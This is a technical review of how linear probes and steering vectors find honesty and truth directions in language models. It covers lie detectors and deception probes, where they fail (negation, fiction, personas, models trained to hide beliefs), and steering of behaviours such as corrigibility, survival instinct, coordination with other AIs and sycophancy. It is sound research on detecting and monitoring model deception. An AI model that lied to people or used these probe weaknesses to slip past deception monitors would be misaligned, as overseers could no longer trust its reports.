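| Animal difference | City difference | Mean | First component | Angle between component and δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° |
| (2, 3) | (2, −3) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
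| (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (0.97, 0.23) | 13° |
| (3, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 0) | (0.47, 0.88) | 62° |

In the second row, the variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, so PCA returns (0, 1), which has no component of the concept. Scaling the differences to length one does not help, because (2, 3) and (2, −3) are equally long. Using labels to choose the sign does not help either, because honest and dishonest examples have the same average score along (0, 1). The mean difference is (2, 0) in every row.

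Zou and colleagues observed failures of this kind when they used very few examples. In a small fraction of runs on question-answering datasets, the first component captured superficial features of the sample, and accuracy was much lower than usual.

The mean also has a general justification. For any vector v and difference d,

E|d − v|² = E|d − E[d]|² + |E[d] − v|²

so the mean difference is the single vector that brings dishonest activations closest, on average, to their honest partners. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* proves this and then compares steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as refusal. The desired answer had an average probability of 71% with the mean and 53% with PCA. This is not quite a test of the method of Zou and colleagues, because the PCA in that comparison, as the paper describes it, leaves out the sign reversals. Its direction was nearly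 perpendicular to the shift between the two groups, which is what one would expect if centring had removed δ.

In their own comparison, Zou and colleagues measured how well each direction classified the scenarios, how much steering with it changed the model's text, and how much accuracy fell after they removed it. The difference between labelled means did best overall, and PCA also did well on all three measures. Logistic regression classified most accurately, but steering with its direction hardly changed the text.

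Large responses in single pairs can also cancel in the mean, as noted in *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a paper on steering a neural network's representation of a particle. In the second row of the table, every difference moves by 3 along the second coordinate, but the shifts cancel in the mean.

### What the shared statement cancels and what the instructions leave in

Subtraction removes the main effects of the shared statement's topic, wording and truth, so a reading vector for honesty is not simply a direction for true text. The instructions themselves do not cancel:

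- **Wording.** One text contains the word "dishonest", and the model can draw on that word at every later token. If "dishonest" also takes more tokens than "honest", the statement starts later in every dishonest text.
- **Role.** Both instructions begin with "Pretend", so the effect of pretending can cancel. The kind of character does not. A dishonest person in a story is often also unpleasant or criminal.
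- **Departure from normal behaviour.** Chat models usually try to answer honestly. The dishonest instruction asks for something unusual, and the honest one does not.

Varying the instruction would average out some effects of wording, but most instructions to be dishonest still describe a bad character and ask for unusual behaviour.

Following an instruction is a separate problem, because it depends on the instruction and the statement together. A true statement follows the honest instruction and breaks the dishonest one, and a false statement does the reverse. Let z be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let ρ be the difference due to following the instruction. The honest-minus-dishonest difference, without noise or other interactions, is then

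d = δ + κ + zρ

δ again stands for honesty alone and κ for the confounds in the list. Zou and colleagues used only true statements, so their average contains δ + κ + ρ. ρ would cancel if they had used equal numbers of true and false statements.

Cutting the statement short also helps, because "The blue whale is the" could still be completed truthfully or falsely. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) leave out the last five tokens of each statement for this reason. Zou and colleagues include activations from the beginning of the statement as well as the end, so ρ probably affects only some of their pairs.

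### Results for honesty

The reading vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples, so the direction works on new statements. This is little evidence that the direction represents honesty, because the held-out examples used the same instructions, and a direction for the word "dishonest" would pass the same test.

Zou and colleagues therefore also tried scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. They built a lie detector by summing each token's dishonesty scores over the middle 20 layers. In one scenario, a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook has to report a grade. The detector responded more strongly when the model claimed a B+ than when it admitted to a D−. It also responded to phrases in which the model only discussed lying, such as "say that I did better". Zou and colleagues presented a few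 illustrative cases and did not measure an error rate.

Steering provides evidence of a causal effect. Adding the vector made the model answer truthfully about the world's highest mountain when it had been prompted to lie, and subtracting the vector made it lie where it had been honest. Zou and colleagues also measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, using the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" with unrelated text from a general instruction dataset. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two Llama 2 chat models.

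| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Difference between the two instructions alone | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| New difference for each question | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The last method runs every question with both instructions and adds the resulting difference, which takes more than three times as much compute. It captures how the effect of the instructions varies with the question, which a single vector cannot do, and it beat the reading vector by 13.8 and 11.6 points. The method also recomputes the difference at each layer after changing the layers before it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

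On TruthfulQA, choosing the most probable answer gave Llama 2 an accuracy of 32.3%, averaged over three model sizes. Reading vectors obtained with the template that asks about truthfulness scored between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which of three sets of examples they came from. Zou and colleagues attribute much of the gap to dishonesty, meaning that the model represents the right answer internally but gives another. A simpler possibility is that an answer's probability depends on how common its wording is. Asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words already raised accuracy to 47.2%.

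### Fiction, code and the word "no"

A lie detector also has to avoid flagging statements when the model is not lying. Levy (2024), in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, rebuilt the honesty detector for Mistral-7B and tested it on several kinds of request. It separated requested lies from requested facts well, but it also gave low honesty scores to invented answers about things that do not exist, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion".

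But the detector also gave low scores to fiction, correct code and arithmetic. Subtracting 3 from 10 "qubiots" looked more dishonest than subtracting 3 from 10 dollars. When Levy forced the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it liked dogs, only "No" triggered the detector. Levy suggests that the detector responds whenever the model does something other than recall facts. That would fit the training pairs, in which the honest instruction always came before an ordinary factual statement.

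The results varied between models. A detector for Phi-3 did not flag fiction or code, but it also missed invented answers. In Mistral-7B, the opposed instructions separated lies from facts much better than the template about the amount of truthfulness did.

Levy tried to correct the response to fiction by adding pairs of fiction and lies, with fiction on the honest side. Neither PCA nor the mean could then distinguish lies from facts, because fiction differs from a lie in many ways that a fact does not, and those large differences dominated both PCA and the mean. Suppose that fact minus lie is (2, 0) and fiction minus lie is (−1, 10). The mean is (0.5, 5), which lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. Logistic regression learned to separate lies from both facts and fiction because it fits a boundary instead of an average shift. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*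 reports that the correction did not carry over to code and reasoning.

### Changing the instruction

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the wording of the instructions affects a probe's performance. They trained 2,000 logistic regression probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of statements, the layer and the tokens. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and the set of statements for 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

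The error formula predicts this kind of imbalance, because each probe averages over about 200 statements but uses only one pair of instructions. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. The variance alone cannot establish this, because the wording and role in the instructions would produce the same pattern. Some of the instructions described different kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, so part of the 70.6% comes from changing the concept.

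Better evidence comes from control pairs about non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking or playing a role. The scores from probes built on these pairs clustered separately from those of the deception probes. If the probes had detected only that the model was following an unusual instruction, the two sets of scores should have looked alike.

A probe built from the original honest and dishonest instructions, slightly reworded, gave very uneven results on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. The AUC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model has to lie convincingly, to 0.374, on questions where the model is under pressure to deny facts it knows. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks an honest response as more deceptive than a deceptive one. In one example, the prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson and asked about known software faults. The model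 answered truthfully, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

The activations contained the missing information. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The best single pair of instructions, chosen in advance on held-out examples, reached an average AUC of only 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after the fact raised the average to 0.797.

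### Lies without an instruction to lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe trained with these instructions caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

They then tested this type of probe on models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The models' written reasoning showed that they held the belief they denied. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold. The probe also did poorly when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide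 the user's gender, so training was not the only cause. The more varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues did not help on prompted lies, where median accuracy went from 0.84 to 0.81.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. The model wrote its own responses, so the statements were not identical. While the model was responding, the directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up answers and 0.44 for omissions. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01.

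The instructed directions from that last token still worked for steering. In scenarios without an instruction to lie, adding an instructed direction raised the average score for made-up answers from 6 to 85 out of 100, more than the direction from spontaneous lies did. This is limited evidence of a shared representation, because a direction that represents having received an instruction to lie would also make the model lie, even if the model does not use that direction when it lies on its own. Subtracting the direction when the model lies unprompted is a better test, because there is no instruction to remove. In the few scenarios where the model had made something up unprompted, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions.

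## True and false statements, with and without "not"

Researchers can also look for a truth direction by changing the statement itself instead of giving the model instructions. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in China" share a city and a template, but only the first is true. A direction averaged over many such pairs often separates true from false statements on other topics too. But if none of the training statements contain "not", the same direction can classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

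### The statement sets

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple statements that Llama 2 models were very likely to understand. Each set covers one topic in one template, and three of the sets have a version with the opposite meaning:

| Topic | Template | Opposite version |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]." | "The city of [city] is not in [country]." |
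| Translations | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." | "The Spanish word '[word]' does not mean '[English word]'." |
| Numbers | "x is larger than y." | "x is smaller than y." |

Every city appears in one true and one false statement, so subtracting the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones cancels the main effect of the city. The country differs within each pair, so its effect does not cancel there. But Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a statement that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other, and the effects of the countries roughly cancel in the average.

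This kind of balancing cannot remove a confound in the number comparisons. In a true statement of the form "x is larger than y", the first number is always larger. A direction for "the first number is larger" would classify the whole set correctly without representing truth.

Marks and Tegmark usually read the activation at the full stop, because the largest differences at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this problem with pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Without the full stop, a direction separated true from false statements slightly better than chance even in the embeddings, before the first layer (mean AUC 0.534 over six models). With the full stop, the last token is the same in both statements, so any difference there must come from computation in the layers.

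### Transfer between sets

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on the others. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. This held for probes found by logistic regression, the difference in means and contrast-consistent search. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so the probes cannot have relied only on features of the numbers. Probes for the 7-billion-parameter model transferred less well.

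Training on statements together with their opposites improved average accuracy on the other sets. Adding negated statements to the city set helped mainly with negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither kind contains "not" and both differ greatly in structure from the test sets. The benefit therefore does not come only from seeing "not" during training.

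Marks and Tegmark explain the improvement by pointing to features that correlate with truth in one set of statements and with falsehood in the opposite set. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, which correlates with truth in statements like "The city of Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in statements like "The city of Beijing is not in China". When a probe is trained on both sets, association no longer predicts truth. Similarly, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements stops the feature "the first number is larger" from predicting truth.

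A probe might also detect how likely a statement is instead of whether it is true. In the affirmative sets, truth correlated with the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to a statement, at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. In the negated sets the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, and that completion makes the statement false.

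As a further control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that makes no factual claims. Each passage ended in either the most probable or the hundredth most probable next token, according to an earlier LLaMA model. These probes were accurate on translations, where likely statements are usually true, but did worse than chance on some of the sets where likely statements are usually false. The truth probes must therefore use something besides likelihood. But the statements are all uncontroversial, so the experiments cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

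The directions also affect the models' answers. Marks and Tegmark gave each model two translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third to label. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. In the table, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled the statement as confidently as one that really had the opposite truth value. All the directions are differences in means.

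| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Adding opposite statements strengthened the causal effect for cities but weakened it for numbers in the 13B model, even though it had improved classification there. The direction for likely text also had a surprisingly large causal effect, so such an effect does not prove that a direction represents truth.

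### Probes that failed on negated statements

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) reports the clearest failures. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains a small neural network to predict from an activation whether a statement is true. Their training data covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They used a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers.

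For each test, they left one topic out of the training data, then tested the probe on that topic and on negations of its statements. They later added the left-out topic to the training data, along with negated statements from another topic. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
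| Negated facts, after the additions | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, after the additions | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. If that feature had no connection to truth in negated statements, accuracy on them would be about 50%. Scores below 50%, such as 37.3%, mean the probe would do better with its answers reversed, so something in the activations must point towards "true" in affirmative statements and towards "false" in negated ones.

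### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two truth directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth and polarity together contribute

τ t_G + τp t_P

to the activation. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-dependent direction t_P reverses when the polarity does.

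The product τp has a simple meaning:

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in China | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in China | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In statistical terms, t_G is the main effect of truth, and t_P is the interaction between truth and polarity (whether the statement contains "not"). The interaction term is 1 when the claim would be true without the "not". A model could therefore have activations along t_P because it represents whether Paris and France belong together, which is close to the association feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed. The interaction is an XOR, like the combination of a name and "not" that Marks later found in Llama 2.

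The word "not" also has a main effect of its own, which is the same for true and false statements. Write it as p v, and let μ stand for everything else that the statements share. The full activation is

a = μ + p v + τ t_G + τp t_P

Schouten and Bloem applied their eigenvalue method to the city statements and found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2. One separates statements by truth (corresponding to t_G), another by whether the claim without "not" is true (t_P), and the third by polarity (v).

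### Balancing polarity

The true-minus-false difference for a given polarity is

(μ + p v + t_G + p t_P) − (μ + p v − t_G − p t_P) = 2(t_G + p t_P)

Subtraction cancels μ and v. It leaves 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If a share q of the pairs is affirmative, the mean polarity is p̄ = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and the average difference is

d̄ = 2(t_G + p̄ t_P)

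With 80% affirmative and 20% negated pairs, p̄ is 0.6. The angles in the table assume that t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long.

| Affirmative pairs | Mean polarity | Average difference | Angle to t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2(t_G + t_P) | 45° |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2(t_G + 0.6 t_P) | 31° |
| 50% | 0 | 2 t_G | 0° |
| 0% | −1 | 2(t_G − t_P) | 45° |

Adding topics doesn't change the first row, because if every template is affirmative, 2t_P is identical in every pair and acts as a confound. Suppose that t_P has length 1, the topic variance is 9, and there is no other error. The expected squared distance between the averaged difference and 2t_G is then 4 + 9 = 13 with one topic, 4.09 with 100 topics and 4.000009 with a million. Using 100 topics in both an affirmative and a negated template reduces it to 0.09.

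Adding templates does not help if they are all affirmative. "Paris is in France", "Paris is a French city" and "France contains Paris" have different wording but the same polarity. If a researcher chose the polarity of each template at random, the expected squared error due to polarity would be 4|t_P|²/T for T templates, or 0.4 with ten templates in this example. Negating exactly half of the templates removes this error.

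A researcher who knows the polarity of each pair can still use an unbalanced dataset. Averaging the affirmative and negated differences separately, and then taking the mean of the two averages, gives 2t_G whatever the mix. The result is noisier than with an even split of the same size, because the smaller group gets as much weight as the larger one. With an 80/20 split, the noise variance is about 1.56 times as large.

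The calculation may partly explain why extra training data helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. When they tested negated facts, their training data contained 550 negated statements and roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, so about 3% were negated and p̄ was about 0.93. Their probes were nonlinear networks, which need not behave like an average difference, but they were still trained almost entirely on affirmative statements.

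### When the wrong sign appears

Whether an unbalanced direction fails on negated statements depends on the relative lengths of t_G and t_P. Projecting the negated true-minus-false difference onto the average difference gives a quantity proportional to

(t_G + p̄ t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − p̄ |t_P|²

if t_G and t_P are perpendicular. With only affirmative training pairs, p̄ is 1, and the average true negated statement scores lower than the average false one whenever t_P is longer than t_G. If the two are equally long, the direction is no better than guessing.

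Vicidomini found that a truth direction derived from affirmative statements strongly reversed on negated ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. Its AUC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, whereas the general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415.

That cosine gives a rough idea of how much balance the model needs. If the two directions are equally long, t_G and t_P are perpendicular, and the cosine is

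(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

A value of −0.415 makes |t_P|² about 2.4 times |t_G|². The average difference then ranks negated statements correctly only if p̄ is below about 0.41, which means at most about 71% of the training pairs can be affirmative. With 80% affirmative and 20% negated pairs, it would still rank negated statements the wrong way round, so including a few negated examples is not always enough.

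PCA can fail even with perfect balance. The mean difference is then 2t_G, but the first component follows whichever of t_G and t_P is longer, as in the earlier example with animals and cities. When Vicidomini ran this analysis without centring the differences, the first component had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

The model explains the causal results of Marks and Tegmark less well. They tested their directions on affirmative statements about translations. Adding the balanced difference, 2t_G, to a false affirmative statement moves it from −t_G − t_P to t_G − t_P, while adding the unbalanced difference, 2(t_G + t_P), moves it to t_G + t_P, the position of a true affirmative statement. If later layers use both directions, balancing should weaken the intervention. It did so for numbers in the 13B model, but it strengthened the intervention for cities. Later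 layers may rely mainly on t_G for cities, or the number comparisons may have introduced other differences.

### Pairs made by adding "not"

A researcher could instead pair a statement with its own negation, as Marks and Tegmark did when they trained contrast-consistent search on cities. This keeps the city and country the same, but leaves a different confound:

| True statement | False statement | True minus false |
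|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Paris is in China | 2t_G + 2t_P |
| Paris is not in China | Paris is not in France | 2t_G − 2t_P |
| Paris is in France | Paris is not in France | 2t_G + 2v |
| Paris is not in China | Paris is in China | 2t_G − 2v |

In the last two rows, the two statements in each pair differ only in the "not", so t_P cancels within the pair. The main effect of "not" remains, and it cancels in the average only if half of the true statements are negated. If the researcher always started with a true affirmative statement and negated it to get the false one, every difference would contain 2v.

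Vicidomini avoids such pairs when estimating the ordinary truth direction, partly because "not" adds a token and shifts the rest of the sentence. Changing "star" to "planet" matches the two sentences more closely, but t_P remains in every difference unless the researcher also includes negated pairs.

### Accuracy and other grammatical forms

Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), on simple affirmative and negated statements. It distinguished true from false simple statements with 94% accuracy. They found the two-dimensional structure in models from several families, including Gemma-7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B.

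They also tested the classifier on 52 scenarios in which the model itself produces a lie after reading some context. In a summary of the paper, Bürger and colleagues give these accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy on realistic lies |
|---|---|
| TTPD | 95 ± 2% |
| Logistic regression | 79 ± 8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 73 ± 12% |

Slides for the conference version by Bürger and colleagues give 93.8 ± 1.5%. With 52 scenarios, one error changes the accuracy by almost two points, so the two figures are practically the same. The gap to the other methods is much larger, and their results varied more.

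Bürger and colleagues report that t_G works reasonably well on unseen topics and types of statement, and when statements end in a different token, such as an exclamation mark. According to an automated summary by AI Paper Reviewer, the paper also examines statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German. Bürger and colleagues leave open how to tell from the activations whether a model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither. Ordinary text often has no clear polarity. For example, "Paris lacks a beach" contains no "not", and "it is not false that ..." contains two negations.

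In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative and negated statements from the same collection, and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". All four did better than chance, but on three of the six topics they did noticeably better with "and" than with "or". To show that the probes were not creating the truth direction, they repeated the training on a version of the model with random weights. The AUC on new statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

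### Changes across layers and models

The relative lengths of the two directions change across a model's layers. Marks and Tegmark plotted city statements and their negations in Llama 2 13B. The directions that separated true from false in the two sets were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. By the cosine formula, t_P was longer than t_G at first, then about as long, and then shorter.

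Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the change across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUC near 0 on the negated statements between layers 4 and 10, but transferred well to them by the middle layers.

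Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. This makes sense if a model first computes whether a city is in a country and only later combines the result with "not". The balancing calculation applies at every layer but matters much less where t_P is short.

Reading a later layer does not solve the problem in every model. Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of an older model, and their probes still failed. Bao and colleagues chose the layer that best separated true from false statements in each model, trained probes on affirmative statements, and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on the following numbers of topics:

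| Model | Topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models, not the probes, because simple probes succeeded when the model was capable enough. But beating chance is a lenient test. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bao and colleagues used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore perform close to chance on negated ones, so it is not surprising that it succeeded on four topics and failed on two.

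A model may also represent the truth of negated statements without using it in its answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared probes with models' answers on negated statements about geography. Probes two thirds of the way through the network separated true from false perfectly, even in base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. In the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, the gap between true and false statements was 4.54 standard deviations for the probe but −0.88 for the answers, so the answers tended to be reversed. After fine-tuning on example responses, the answers also reached 4.54. The base model's output may have relied more on whether the place names belonged together than on the negation.

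### Other features that interact with truth

Balancing removes only the interactions a researcher has thought of. A reader commenting on the paper's summary asked whether t_G might combine several features, such as one that reverses when a statement is in French. The reply was that Bürger and colleagues could not rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change in the data.

The same calculation applies to other features that interact with truth, such as language. Let l be 1 for English and −1 for French, and let t_L be the interaction between truth and language. The average difference becomes 2(t_G + p̄ t_P + l̄ t_L). If every statement is in English, l̄ is 1, so t_L remains in the result even when there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

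The truth direction can vary with the kind of fact. Vicidomini compared a single direction with a full linear probe on CounterFact, a set of factual statements, and on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA. The single direction's AUC fell from 0.792 on CounterFact alone to 0.638 on the mixture, while the probe's fell only from 0.854 to 0.841. The information about truth was still present, but one direction could not capture it for both kinds of material.

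The same problem appears with harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions transferred much less well to statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, but their classifiers predict whether a model's own answer is correct, not whether a given statement is true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) takes the middle position that some of a model's truth directions apply across many domains and others to only a few.

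Evidence from searches for additional directions is harder to interpret. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) searched Gemma 2 9B for sets of two to five perpendicular truth directions. The ordinary difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the first direction in each set and below 0.00000001 with the others. Values that small are far too close to zero for unrelated directions in a real network, so the search method probably forced the other directions to be perpendicular to the difference in means. The paper instead takes the similarities as confirmation that the difference captures only one part of a larger truth subspace.

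Personas provide a more practical test of whether a probe separates truth from other features. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to adopt characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on the 8,916 responses. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. The persona's main effect is then the same on both sides, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the persona instead of the falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues, who include Bürger, call for training data in which truth does not correlate with other concepts.

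## Multiple-choice answers used to build steering vectors

Researchers can build a steering vector from a single contrast pair or by averaging activation differences over hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Averaging makes the vector more stable, but the question format can cause the vector to capture the letters "A" and "B" along with the behaviour.

### Activation addition

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and padded the shorter one with spaces if needed to match lengths. They ran both through a model, subtracted the activations at one layer, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength, and added the result near the start of a new prompt. GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love-minus-hate vector, it continued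 "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

They also made a vector for weddings by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". When they added the vector at the best layer, over 90% of the model's continuations contained words related to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also improved the model's predictions of real text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and by 0.6% on other sentences. Putting "weddings" before each sentence lowered perplexity about as much on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others.

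The choice of the second prompt can matter. When Turner and colleagues subtracted a blank space from "Love", the model kept insulting the reader. This is a single example, but the additive model suggests an explanation. Suppose that, relative to the blank, the activation for "Love" is m + δ/2 and the activation for "Hate" is m − δ/2, where m is what the two words share, such as strong feelings towards someone. Subtracting the blank from "Love" then leaves m + δ/2, which includes the shared part and only half of the difference between love and hate. Subtracting "Hate" instead gives the full difference, δ.

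Even a well-matched pair has unintended differences, and a method that uses only one pair cannot average them out. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and the steered model directed visitors to the Vatican. But Rome is a city and France is a country, so the vector also contains the difference between cities and countries.

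### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model reads that its developers would like it to use more slang, and it must choose between consenting (A) and not consenting (B). The wanted behaviour is corrigibility, a willingness to accept changes and corrections, so A is the wanted answer.

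They build the vector as follows:

1. Make two copies of the question with both options. Add the letter of the wanted answer to one copy and the other letter to the other copy.
2. Record the activation at the letter in each copy, and subtract the unwanted one from the wanted one.
3. Average the differences over all the questions.
4. Add the average, multiplied by a chosen strength, at every position after the user's prompt.

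The two copies are identical up to the last token, so the main effect of the question cancels exactly. A single letter can still carry information about behaviour because the model has already processed the option it stands for. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue after the letter, the continuation usually justified the chosen option. In one question, a Sikh user asks the model which of two views it agrees with. The model wrote as if it were a Sikh after the letter for the user's view, and produced text about there being other spiritual paths after the other letter.

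The tests covered seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. The table gives the average probability of the wanted answer on 50 new questions per behaviour, with the vector subtracted, absent or added at layer 13.

| Behaviour | Training pairs | 7B: subtracted | 7B: none | 7B: added | 13B: subtracted | 13B: none | 13B: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 360 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
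| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 950 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (flattering the user) | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

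The survival scores seem to measure the opposite of what their name suggests. The "positive" system prompt for this behaviour describes a model that is happy to be turned off, and adding the vector made the model accept being unplugged.

Subtracting the vector lowered the probability in all 14 cases, and adding it raised the probability in 11. Adding the sycophancy vector made sycophantic answers less likely in both models. The number of pairs does not explain which vectors worked. The sycophancy vector came from 1,000 pairs and had a weak effect, while the corrigibility vector came from only 290 and had one of the strongest effects.

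The vectors' effects on free text also differed from their effects on multiple-choice questions, so multiple-choice results do not reliably predict how the model will write. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 7B model's written answers from 0 to 10. Adding the sycophancy vector raised the average rating from 0.58 to 1.26, although it had lowered the multiple-choice score. The refusal vector changed the rating by only 0.02, although it had raised the multiple-choice probability from 0.42 to 0.89.

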